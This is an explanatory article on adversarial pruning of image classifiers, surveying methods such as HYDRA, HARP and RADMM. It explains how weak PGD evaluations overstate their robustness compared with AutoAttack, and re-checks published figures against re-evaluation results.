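# Do adversarial pruning methods keep their reported robustness under strong, uniform tests?

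## What is adversarial pruning, and what do its methods claim?

Adversarial pruning removes most of a neural network's weights while trying to keep the network resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to cause a wrong output. It combines two older lines of work. Pruning dates back to the late 1980s and makes networks small enough for devices with little memory or computing power. Work on adversarial robustness aims to stop classifiers, mostly image classifiers, from failing on adversarial examples. A car's camera system, for example, might need a network that is both small and robust.

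The two aims conflict, since robust training seems to need large networks. In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained networks of different sizes on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. After ordinary training, their smallest network classified 98.25% of the test images correctly, but 0% once they attacked those images. After robust training, it scored 11.35% with or without an attack, the same as if it had called every digit a 1. A network four times as wide reached 98.15% on unmodified images and 91.38% on attacked ones after the same training. When they pruned that wide network down to the smallest size, it kept 96.22% and 89.41%, so a small network could be robust, but they obtained one only by starting from a large one.

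On colour photographs, which are harder to classify, pruning only partly closed the gap between small and wide networks. Their smallest network, trained directly, classified 57.16% of unmodified images and 34.40% of attacked images correctly. Pruning a network sixteen times as wide down to that size raised these figures to 64.17% and 37.99%, but the wide network scored 82.71% and 49.31% before pruning. They also noticed that robust training leaves fewer weights near zero than ordinary training does, which makes a robust network harder to prune.

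### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Most experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and two standard image networks, ResNet18 and VGG16. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy.

An attacker who could repaint the whole picture would always win, so researchers fix a perturbation budget, the largest change an attack may make. They usually measure it in the L-infinity norm, which looks only at the pixel value that changed most, and set it at 8/255. Colour values in an image file run from 0 to 255. The budget therefore lets an attack move each value up or down by at most 8: a value of 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108, and every value in the picture may move at once. Lee, Kim and Ro (2022), in *Masking Adversarial Damage*, write the worst such change as

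$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)$$

where $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss (a measure of how wrong the output is) and $\epsilon$ the budget.

For a deep network this maximum is out of reach in practice, and attacks approximate it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, moves every value a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, clips the result back into the budget and repeats:

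$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x^t), y)\right)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the clipping operation. For example, Zhao and Wressnegger (2024) take ten steps of 2/255 each in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. A network that classifies an image correctly after ten steps of PGD may misclassify it under a stronger attack, so robust accuracy is an upper bound on the network's worst-case accuracy within that budget. The usual stricter test is AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks with fixed settings.

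The standard defence is adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues put in 2018 as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i)$$

The inner maximisation runs an attack, normally PGD, on each training image. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. Because every training step includes an attack, this takes several times as much computation as ordinary training. Two later variants, TRADES and MART, use the same scheme with different losses.

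### Pruning as a search for a mask

Call the network before any pruning the dense model, and call the share of weights removed the sparsity. At 90% sparsity one weight in ten remains, at 99% one in a hundred. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, a survey of the field, describe a pruning decision as a binary mask $m$ with one entry per weight: 1 keeps the weight and 0 deletes it. If the network has $p$ weights and the target sparsity is $s$, the mask may contain at most $k = \lfloor p(1-s) \rfloor$ ones. Adversarial pruning then means finding

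$$m^* \in \arg\min_{\|m\|_0 \le k} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f_{\theta \odot m}(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i)$$

where $\|m\|_0$ counts the ones and $\theta \odot m$ multiplies each weight by its mask entry. Take out the inner maximisation and what remains is ordinary pruning, with the same constraint but a loss on clean images only.

Choosing which weights to keep is a combinatorial problem because each weight is either kept or removed. A toy network of 100 weights, of which ten may stay, has about 17 trillion possible masks. *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compresses a network of 21 million weights. Gradient descent cannot optimize a mask directly, because the entries must be 0 or 1 and cannot change gradually. Testing the weights one at a time and adding up the results does not work either, because how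 much a weight matters depends on which others remain.

The oldest way to avoid this search is magnitude pruning, which deletes the weights with the smallest absolute values on the assumption that they contribute least. Early work on adversarial pruning applied it to an adversarially trained network, then trained the remaining weights further (fine-tuning) to recover some of the lost performance. Nearly all later methods try to make a better choice of which weights to delete.

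### When the methods prune, and what they remove

Piras and colleagues read more than 50 papers on pruning and robustness and found 26 methods that aim to produce a pruned, robust network. They sorted the methods first by when pruning happens, and the 2025 journal version of their survey keeps this classification.

Fifteen of the 26 methods prune after training. They train a dense model adversarially, apply the pruning mask and fine-tune. Most prune in one shot, but a few repeat the pruning and fine-tuning in rounds until they reach the target sparsity. The difference between the two schedules was negligible in the papers that compared them.

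Six methods prune before training. Most of them do some training first, but only to find a promising subnetwork, which they then train from the start. The idea comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, the conjecture that a large untrained network contains small subnetworks that could match the full network's performance if trained alone.

The remaining five methods prune during training, adjusting the mask and weights together in a single run. Such methods often restore weights they deleted earlier and delete others to keep the sparsity constant.

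Pruning methods also differ in what they remove. Unstructured pruning deletes individual weights anywhere in the network, while structured pruning deletes whole filters or channels, the building blocks of an image network's layers. Deleting a filter makes the network smaller on any hardware. Deleting individual weights leaves scattered zeros, which bring only a limited speed-up unless the hardware can exploit them, but it allows far more freedom in choosing what to delete. When Ye and colleagues compared the options on CIFAR-10, deleting individual weights preserved both accuracies best and deleting filters did worst. Of the 26 methods, 21 offer unstructured pruning and 13 offer structured pruning, with some offering both.

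Methods also differ in layer-wise sparsity. Some delete the same share of weights from every layer, while others, 15 of the 26, fix only the total and let some layers lose more than others. The choice matters most in layers with few weights. The first layer of VGG16 has 1,728, so an equal share at 99.9% sparsity leaves about two to pass the whole image to the rest of the network. Zhao and Wressnegger found that BCS-P, a method that samples its connections at random from a learned distribution, left exactly two there, and they blame this for its collapse to 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

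The table gives the place of ten of the methods in the taxonomy of Piras and colleagues.

| Method | When it prunes | What it removes | Sparsity across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADMM | after training | weights or filters | equal |
| HYDRA | after training | weights | equal |
| HARP | after training | weights or filters | unequal |
| PwoA | after training | weights | equal |
| MAD | after training | weights | unequal |
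| Li20 | before training | weights | unequal |
| RobustBird | before training | weights | unequal |
| RST | before training | weights | equal |
| TwinRep | during training | weights or filters | unequal |
| FlyingBird | during training | weights | unequal |

### How the methods choose

RADMM, the method of Ye and colleagues, treats pruning as constrained optimisation. It deletes the smallest weights, but first trains the network so that deleting them does little harm. It uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a standard technique for splitting a constrained problem into two easier ones. The algorithm keeps a second, sparse copy $z$ of the weights. In each round, it trains the real weights $\theta$ adversarially with an added penalty, $\frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta - z + u\|^2$, that pulls them towards the copy. It then rebuilds $z$ by keeping the largest entries of $\theta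 + u$ in each layer and setting the rest to zero. The term $u$ accumulates the difference between $\theta$ and $z$, so the pull grows stronger where they keep differing. Over many rounds, the weights that are zero in $z$ shrink towards zero in $\theta$ too, so deleting them at the end changes the network little. Ye and colleagues call this concurrent training and pruning, but the survey classes it as pruning after training because the ADMM stage starts from a network that is already robust.

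PwoA also uses ADMM, but it fine-tunes the pruned network by distillation. The network learns to reproduce the outputs of the robust dense model it came from, whereas the other methods run adversarial training again.

ATMC, from Gui and colleagues, is not among the survey's 26 methods. It combines pruning with matrix factorization and quantization, and optimizes all three together. It writes each layer's weight matrix as $W = UV + C$, where $C$ is a correction, and limits the total number of non-zero entries in $U$, $V$ and $C$ across the whole network. It also allows each matrix at most $2^b$ distinct non-zero values, so that $b$ bits can encode each non-zero entry. ATMC minimizes the adversarial training loss under these constraints, using ADMM to handle the sparsity limit separately from the limit on distinct values.

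**Learned importance scores.** In *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) object to borrowing the magnitude rule from ordinary pruning, since the smallest weights are not necessarily the ones that can be removed without harming robustness. Their method freezes the trained weights and gives each one a real-valued score that training can adjust. The network uses only the weights with the top $k$ scores. The algorithm attacks this reduced network, measures the loss and updates every score, including those of removed weights, so a removed weight can return.

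The rule "1 if the score is in the top $k$, otherwise 0" is flat almost everywhere, so its true gradient there is zero and can't be used to update the scores. *S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a remedy called the straight-through estimator. In the backward pass, the algorithm treats the derivative of the mask with respect to the score as 1, so the gradient passes through the thresholding unchanged.

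Much of HYDRA's advantage over magnitude pruning, at least at 90% sparsity, depends on its initial scores. HYDRA sets these in proportion to the trained weights, so the search starts close to magnitude pruning and improves on it. When Sehwag and colleagues pruned VGG16 to 90% sparsity, this method reached 49.5% robust accuracy, compared with 47.7% for plain magnitude pruning. When they started from random scores instead, it reached only about 45%.

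HARP, from Zhao and Wressnegger, uses the same kind of scores and also learns how much of each layer to keep. Each layer gets a trainable number, which a sigmoid function converts into the share of weights to keep. That share cannot fall below a tenth of the overall target, so no layer vanishes. HARP penalises the network while it holds more weights than the target allows, and raises the penalty in steps to favour robustness at first and compression later. In the paper's ablation on ResNet18 at 99% sparsity, learning only the layer shares gave 46.64% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD, learning only the scores gave 43.69%, and learning both gave 50.36%.

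S2AP is a more recent technique that can be added to such methods. Small changes in the scores can flip many mask entries, which makes the search unstable. S2AP therefore shifts the scores in the direction that most increases the robust loss and computes the update at that point, which favours masks that survive small changes in the scores. On ResNet18 at 90% sparsity, it raised HARP's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.47% to 50.34%.

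RST applies scores to a network with random weights and searches for a mask under which the untrained network is already robust. It never trains or fine-tunes the weights, which makes it the extreme form of the lottery ticket idea. Its results are best read separately from those of the other methods, which all adjust the weights.

**Adversarial saliency.** MAD, from Lee and colleagues, estimates what deleting a group of weights would do to the loss on attacked images. It revives a technique from 1990, Optimal Brain Damage, which approximates the change in loss by its curvature, the second derivatives collected in the Hessian matrix $H$. The older method assumes that training has brought the loss to a minimum, where the first derivatives vanish. On attacked images that assumption fails, because even a robust network gets many of them wrong. MAD therefore first optimises a soft mask $m^*$,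 with entries between 0 and 1, under which the network does well on attacked images. It then computes

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\theta \odot (1-m^*)]^\top H\, [\theta \odot (1-m^*)]$$

and deletes the weights with the lowest values. Unlike Optimal Brain Damage, the formula takes account of weights that act together, although the full Hessian is too large to use and MAD approximates it in blocks. One by-product of the analysis was that the weights of the first layer are especially sensitive to adversarial perturbations.

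**Reparameterisation.** TwinRep replaces each weight by a product of two, $\theta = w_1 w_2$, and trains both factors adversarially. Piras and colleagues compare the effect to weight decay, a penalty on squared weights that keeps them small. The effect may be somewhat stronger if training also applies weight decay to the factors. The smallest possible value of $\frac{1}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ for a given $\theta$ is $|\theta|$, so decaying the factors can act as a penalty on the absolute value of $\theta$, which, unlike a penalty on its square, drives many weights to zero. *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization with Reparameterization, Weight Decay, and Adaptive Learning* (2026) traces this observation to Grandvalet, who proved it for the linear case in 1998. After shrinking the weights, TwinRep deletes the smallest ones.

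**Early subnetworks and regrowth.** Adversarially trained networks do much better on their training images than on new ones. *Sparsity Winning Twice* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposes two methods that aim to use sparsity to narrow this gap and reduce the computation needed for training.

RobustBird trains a dense model briefly and, after each epoch (one pass through the training images), records which weights magnitude pruning would keep. Once that set stays the same over several epochs, RobustBird fixes it as the mask and trains the resulting subnetwork adversarially. According to Chen and colleagues, the search can use ordinary training, which takes less compute, so the mask can come from a network with no robustness. The survey's table lists the search as adversarial, which does not match their description. Li20, the survey's label for a method from 2020, also looks for a subnetwork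 early in training. It uses adversarial training during the search, removes the smallest weights across the whole network in a single step, and trains the remaining weights.

FlyingBird starts from a random sparse mask and trains adversarially, without ever training a dense model. At regular intervals it deletes the smallest remaining weights and restores an equal number of absent ones, choosing those for which the loss has the largest gradient and starting them at zero. Because it ranks weights across the whole network, one layer can lose weights while another gains them during training. A variant, FlyingBird+, also changes the total number of weights. It prunes more when the gap between results on training and validation images has widened in most of the recent epochs, and regrows more when the validation loss stalls.

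### What the papers claim

Although the methods vary, the papers make much the same claim, that a network can lose 90% or even 99% of its weights and stay almost as robust. Zhao and Wressnegger make the strongest version of this claim. Their dense ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 82.89% and a robust accuracy of 45.30% under AutoAttack. After HARP removed 99% of the weights, clean accuracy fell to 80.13% and robust accuracy rose slightly to 45.58%.

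Sehwag and colleagues make a more modest claim for HYDRA. Their dense VGG16 had 82.7% clean accuracy and 51.9% robust accuracy under PGD with 50 steps. At 90% sparsity it had 80.5% and 49.5%, and at 99% it had 73.2% and 41.7%, about ten points less robust accuracy than the dense network. Chen and colleagues claim gains in robust accuracy of up to 0.6 points and reductions in computation of 80% to 88%.

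The small loss in robustness is measured against the dense model, which in these experiments already misclassifies about half of the attacked images. It is also mostly a finding about small images. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and with a smaller budget of 4/255, HARP's dense ResNet50 had 28.79% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. That fell to 22.57% at 90% sparsity and 11.24% at 99%. According to the HARP paper, limiting the decline on large datasets remains a challenge.

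Comparing published figures does not reliably show which adversarial pruning method is best, because results for even a single method vary widely. For HYDRA on VGG16, with CIFAR-10 and 99% sparsity, the literature offers at least three results. Sehwag and colleagues report 73.2% clean and 41.7% robust accuracy in one experiment, and 59.9% and 37.9% in another, where they used the plainer adversarial training of Madry and colleagues. Zhao and Wressnegger ran HYDRA themselves and got 67.33% and 41.47%, under PGD with ten steps instead of 50. Clean accuracy varies by 13 points across these results, which is often more than the difference between rival methods.

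Different starting points explain part of this. The better pair of figures in the HYDRA paper comes from a training recipe that uses additional images, which most competing methods did not have. Sparsity also varies, with RADMM including results at 93.75% while other papers report 90%, 95% or 99%. Ye and colleagues reported the network from the point in training when loss on the test images was lowest, which probably inflates the result a little.

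The attacks differ as well. According to the survey's text, only nine of the 26 methods were tested against AutoAttack in their own papers (ten according to its table), some of them in only a few trials. Most papers relied on PGD, with varying numbers of steps. Each new paper compares its method with only a handful of earlier ones, and even that is sometimes difficult. Zhao and Wressnegger, for example, could not fully reproduce MAD and had to copy its published numbers. Piras and colleagues concluded that they could not derive a ranking from the literature, and set out to retest the methods at fixed sparsities under the same attack.

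## How can a weak attack make a pruned network look robust?

A failed attack on an image shows only that this attack, with these settings, found no adversarial example. One may still exist. Robust accuracy counts every failed attack in the network's favour, so it rises when the network becomes more robust or when the attack becomes weaker.

Checking every permitted change to an image is infeasible, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values and a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each. In *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, so an efficient method that works for every network is unlikely to exist.

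Certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving, for as many images as it can, that no change within the budget alters the output. Sometimes this bound is close to the upper bound from attacks. For one MNIST network whose training aimed at such proofs, the proven figure is 93.32%, and the attacks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) left 93.96% of the images correct, so the true value must lie between the two. But certified bounds are often much too low, especially if training did not prepare the network for them. For most networks, the practical question is how far the upper bound from an attack is above the true value.

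### How PGD fails

Running PGD requires choosing the number of steps, the step size, the starting point and the loss, and a bad choice of any one can make the result unreliable.

Suppose the budget is 8/255 and the attack starts from the original image. Ten steps of 0.5/255 can move a value by at most 5/255, so the attack can't use its full budget. With steps of 16/255, each step overshoots and clipping pulls the value back to the edge of the budget, so every value ends up changed by +8/255 or −8/255 and the attack tests almost nothing in between.

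Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next, for 1,000 iterations on adversarially trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They tested seven step sizes, from twice the budget down to a hundredth of it. Except with very small steps, the loss levelled off after a few iterations, and no step size raised it as high as their own attack did. Extra iterations help little once the loss has levelled off, so PGD with 50 steps may be hardly stronger than PGD with 20. The number of iterations, which papers usually quote, is therefore a poor guide to an attack's strength.

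The starting point matters because the loss has many local peaks within the budget, and PGD climbs towards one near where it began. If that peak is too low to change the output, the attack fails, even if there is a higher one elsewhere. The usual remedy is to restart from several random points and count the image as misclassified if any run succeeds. Each restart takes as much compute as the first run, so people are tempted to run the attack only once.

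The choice of loss can do the most damage. A classifier's last layer gives each class a number, its logit $z_i$, and the class with the largest logit wins. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities $p_i$, and the usual cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

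If the network is very sure of the correct answer, $p_y$ is almost 1 and the other probabilities are almost 0, so every term nearly vanishes. PGD under the L-infinity norm can still use a tiny gradient, because it needs only the sign. But if the computer rounds the tiny numbers to zero, there is no sign to follow, and the pixel value doesn't change.

A network can make a gradient-based attack fail without being robust. Multiplying all its logits by 1,000 changes none of its decisions but can reduce the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein showed the reverse on a published CIFAR-10 network from Atzmon and colleagues. At the network's original scale, nearly all entries of the gradient were zero and 100 iterations of PGD achieved very little. The same attack worked far better after they divided the logits by a constant.

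### A loss that does not depend on scale

An attack can avoid this problem by comparing logits directly. The Carlini–Wagner loss, $-z_y + \max_{i\ne y} z_i$, is the gap between the best wrong class and the correct one, and it turns positive exactly when the network errs. But it still grows and shrinks with the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein therefore divide by another gap, and call the result the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

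$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ is the largest logit and $z_{\pi_3}$ the third largest. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the DLR loss is $-(5-3)/(5-1) = -0.5$. Multiplying the logits by 10 leaves the DLR loss unchanged, at $-(50-30)/(50-10) = -0.5$, but lowers the cross-entropy loss from about 0.14 to about 0.000000002. If the logits are multiplied by 100 instead, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probabilities of both wrong classes to zero, so the cross-entropy gradient is also zero.

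While the network classifies an input correctly, the DLR loss lies between −1 and 0. If an attack changes the logits to 4.2, 4 and 1, with the correct class first, the loss rises to about −0.06. If the attack then changes them to 3.9, 4.1 and 1, the network predicts the second class and the loss is about +0.06.

AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class $t$:

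$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - \bar z}$$

Here $\bar z$ is the average of the third and fourth largest logits. The denominator had to change because, when the target class has the third largest logit, the numerator would be exactly minus the original denominator. The loss would then equal −1 whatever the logits were, and the attack would have no gradient to follow.

### What AutoAttack runs

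The first of AutoAttack's four attacks is Auto-PGD (APGD) with the cross-entropy loss. APGD is PGD with momentum and an automatically adjusted step size. The initial step size is twice the budget, large enough to cross the whole permitted range. In a run of 100 iterations, APGD checks its progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size and returns to the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved and the previous check did not change the step size.

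The second attack also uses APGD, but with the targeted DLR loss. It runs nine times, each time towards a different wrong class, which covers every wrong class in CIFAR-10.

The third, FAB, searches for the smallest input change that alters the predicted class, and succeeds if that change is within the budget. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as locally flat and moves towards it, again for nine targets.

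The last is the Square Attack, which uses no gradients and so still works when they vanish. It makes random changes, checks the network's output scores and keeps the changes that help, using up to 5,000 queries. It is usually weaker than the other attacks on CIFAR-10.

All settings are the same for every network, so researchers don't have to make the choices that go wrong in PGD and aren't tempted to stop tuning an attack once their own network survives it.

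An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, so the combined robust accuracy can't be higher than the robust accuracy under the strongest single attack. It is lower whenever another attack fools an image that the strongest one misses. If one attack fools the network on images 1 to 50 of a hundred and another on images 41 to 90, each alone gives 50% robust accuracy, but together they give 10%. To save time, the software runs the attacks in order and tries each one only on the images that survived the earlier ones. Averaging the four results would overstate robustness, since an attack that failed completely would raise the score.

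The table gives Croce and Hein's results for five CIFAR-10 networks published by Hendrycks, Rice, Pang, Atzmon and Xiao with their colleagues. The budget is 8/255 for the first three networks and almost the same, 0.031, for the last two. All figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
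| Hendrycks | 87.11 | 57.23 | 54.94 | 55.27 | 61.99 | 54.92 |
| Rice | 85.34 | 57.00 | 53.43 | 53.83 | 61.37 | 53.42 |
| Pang | 80.89 | 57.07 | 43.50 | 44.06 | 49.73 | 43.48 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The first three networks are equally robust to within a quarter of a point under the cross-entropy attack, but AutoAttack puts one of them about ten points below the other two. The cross-entropy attack barely lowers the Atzmon network's clean accuracy because the gradient vanishes. On the Xiao network, FAB fails entirely and the attack without gradients works best.

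### The 2020 test

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. In all but one case, it gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight.

The exception was a network for which AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 52.84% and the original paper reported 52.81%. The original evaluation used a variant of PGD with 200 iterations and 180 restarts, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack. PGD can evidently produce a good estimate with enough computation.

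The comparison is slightly inexact. Some papers reported figures from only part of the test set, and Croce and Hein trained a new network from the published code when the original was unavailable. Either difference could shift a result a little, but is very unlikely to shift it by 30 points.

The loss function seems to have mattered more than the step size. On the 43 networks trained for the L-infinity norm, Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, all run for the same number of iterations. With the cross-entropy loss, the PGD version that was most often strongest left an average of 54.84% of images correctly classified, and APGD left 54.00%. Replacing cross-entropy with DLR lowered APGD's figure to 48.53%. Some of that drop comes from a few badly broken defences whose gradients had vanished, but the first two rows of the table show a gap of two or three points between the losses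 on networks that were not broken.

The test is now outdated, and AutoAttack has long been the usual minimum. RobustBench did much to make it a standard. For CIFAR-10, the leaderboard fixes the L-infinity budget at 8/255, runs AutoAttack independently of the submitters, and marks entries that used additional training images, because these give a clear advantage. By 2021 it held more than 120 evaluations, and the RobustBench paper cites the entry by Sehwag and colleagues as an example of networks that are both robust and compact.

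### What AutoAttack can still miss

AutoAttack is only a set of attacks, so its result is an upper bound too. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. It works best on ordinary classifiers. RobustBench excludes three kinds of network on which standard attacks tend to fail for reasons unrelated to robustness: those whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, for example because they round their inputs to a few levels; those that behave randomly; and those that solve an optimisation problem for every image they classify.

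Such networks need an adaptive attack, which a researcher designs for the particular defence. Pruning alone does not put a network in any of these groups, because multiplying weights by a fixed mask leaves an ordinary network with fewer connections.

AutoAttack can occasionally overestimate the robustness of even an ordinary classifier. The Xiao network had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack cut to 18.50%. Square Attack did much better than the attacks that use gradients, despite having less information, which suggests that something is obstructing the gradients. When Croce and colleagues ran Square with 30 random restarts instead of one, robust accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square lowers the robust accuracy left by the gradient attacks by more than 0.2 points. In 2021 the Xiao network was the only one on the leaderboard with this warning.

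Better general attacks have since lowered AutoAttack's figures only slightly. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, studied how attacks choose their starting points. One existing technique picks a random direction in the space of logits, changes the image so that its logits move that way, and starts PGD from there. On 11 defended networks, they found that the directions behind successful attacks were biased, and that each network had its own bias. Their attack records this bias during its first run and chooses those directions more often in later runs. Before each restart, it also drops the images with the lowest loss, so that it uses its remaining iterations on images it is more likely to attack successfully.

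This attack gave lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 47 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks in their main comparison, by an average of 0.1 points, and used about a tenth as many forward passes through the network. Two of the 47 came from pruning methods. Robust accuracy fell from 57.14% under AutoAttack to 57.06% under this attack for a HYDRA network, and from 40.41% to 40.26% for a network from DNR, a method that prunes during training.

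Differences this small suggest that AutoAttack's estimates are close to the true robustness of pruned networks that went through adversarial training. They don't prove it, because the attack from Liu and colleagues also relies on gradients, and whatever hides an adversarial example from one gradient attack may hide it from another. But plain PGD was further off on the same two networks. With four restarts of 25 iterations and a loss that compares logits directly, it gave robust accuracies of 58.27% and 42.15%, between one and two points above AutoAttack's.

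### How the pruning papers tested their networks

All 26 methods in the survey by Piras and colleagues were tested with PGD in their own papers. The survey's table also marks ten of them for AutoAttack: HYDRA, HARP, PwoA, MAD, Deadwooding, FSRP, RobustBird, FlyingBird, TwinRep and BCS-P. Its text says nine, and the 2025 journal version still has this mismatch. A mark means only that AutoAttack appears somewhere in the method's paper. HYDRA has one, for example, but Sehwag and colleagues' VGG16 figures came from PGD with 50 steps.

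The earliest of these papers could not have used AutoAttack, which did not exist yet, but the results are still hard to trust. Of the 16 methods without a mark, eight were tested only against PGD. Another four were also tested against FGSM, which is in effect PGD with a single step and so adds almost no information. Only the remaining four were tested against a different kind of attack. RADMM, Heracles and InTrain faced the Carlini–Wagner attack, and RSR faced ZOO, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs.

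The survey also criticizes short runs. Its table has a column for whether a method was tested with more than ten PGD iterations. It marks three methods, RSR, FRE and SR-GKP, as falling short, and lists two more whose papers don't specify a number. But HARP passes even though Zhao and Wressnegger used ten-step PGD for some of their main comparisons, so the threshold may have been ten or more. Because the loss levels off so quickly, these short runs are probably a smaller problem than the dozen papers that used no attack beyond PGD and FGSM.

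Only the HYDRA paper measured robust accuracy at several perturbation budgets. The other papers reported it at a single budget, usually 8/255 on CIFAR-10, even though minimum-norm attacks such as FAB can measure it at every budget in one run.

Weak tests inflate the results of some kinds of network more than others. The drops of 30 points or more in 2020 mostly involved defences with obstructed gradients. Nearly all pruning methods use adversarial training, and Croce and colleagues found that most networks robust in the L-infinity norm are underconfident, meaning that they assign their answers lower probabilities than their accuracy justifies. Such a network is unlikely to have logits so large that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes, so overestimating its robustness by a few points is more plausible than overestimating it by forty.

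An error of a few points can still change which pruning method looks more robust, because the error varies between networks. In Croce and Hein's tests, APGD with cross-entropy overstated robustness compared with AutoAttack by 0.7 points for Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, 2.2 for the TRADES network and 3.6 for the Rice network. By comparison, HYDRA's lead over magnitude pruning on VGG16 at 90% sparsity, measured with PGD, was 1.8 points.

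## How much did the original papers overstate robustness?

Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2023), in *Samples on Thin Ice*, measured the error for ATMC, RADMM (which they call ADMM) and HYDRA. For each method, they tested two kinds of network, each at 90% and 95% sparsity, for a total of twelve CIFAR-10 networks. They attacked every network on the same 1,000 images with the "plus" version of AutoAttack, which adds untargeted runs and extra restarts to the usual ensemble.

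The table compares their results with the robust accuracy they list as reported. This is the figure from the original paper. If the paper gave none for that sparsity, it is the figure they got by training a network with the method's own code. WRN-28-4 is a wide variant of ResNet.

| Method | Network | Sparsity | Reported | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATMC | ResNet34 | 90% | 43.78 | 38.20 | 5.58 |
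| ATMC | ResNet34 | 95% | 43.24 | 36.30 | 6.94 |
| ATMC | ResNet18 | 90% | 41.83 | 36.90 | 4.93 |
| ATMC | ResNet18 | 95% | 42.75 | 35.70 | 7.05 |
| RADMM | ResNet18 | 90% | 43.37 | 44.07 | −0.70 |
| RADMM | ResNet18 | 95% | 44.17 | 43.00 | 1.17 |
| RADMM | VGG16 | 90% | 43.56 | 40.50 | 3.06 |
| RADMM | VGG16 | 95% | 43.96 | 38.20 | 5.76 |
| HYDRA | WRN-28-4 | 90% | 55.20 | 52.80 | 2.40 |
| HYDRA | WRN-28-4 | 95% | 54.20 | 50.90 | 3.30 |
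| HYDRA | VGG16 | 90% | 49.50 | 46.70 | 2.80 |
| HYDRA | VGG16 | 95% | 48.70 | 45.10 | 3.60 |

Robust accuracy fell in eleven of the twelve cases, and the average difference over all twelve is 3.8 points. Two of the differences printed in the paper are wrong. Subtraction gives 4.93, not 2.23, for ATMC's ResNet18 at 90% sparsity, and 3.06, not 3.60, for RADMM's VGG16 at 90%. The paper's text repeats the first mistake by giving 2.23 as ATMC's smallest drop, but every ATMC network lost at least 4.9 points.

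### Sampling error

An attack on an image either succeeds or fails, so robust accuracy on a random sample varies in the same way as the share of heads in a series of coin tosses. If the true robust accuracy is $p$ and the sample has $n$ images, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 40% robust accuracy, the standard error for a sample of 1,000 images is about 1.5 points. Roughly one such sample in twenty would give a figure that differs from the full test set's by more than 3 points.

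Ten of the twelve drops are larger than one standard error, the exceptions being those of the two RADMM ResNet18 networks. Seven of those ten are also larger than two standard errors. The other three are RADMM's VGG16 at 90% sparsity, whose drop of 3.06 points is just under two standard errors, and HYDRA's two networks at 90%, whose drops of 2.40 and 2.80 points are further below.

The twelve results are not independent, because they share one sample of images, and an unusually hard sample would lower them all. However, the sample seems to have been slightly easy. Piras and colleagues also counted correct answers on all 10,000 test images, and all twelve networks had higher clean accuracy on the sample than on this full set, by 0.35 to 1.43 points. Their robust accuracy on the sample is probably a little high too, so the true drops may be slightly larger than those in the table.

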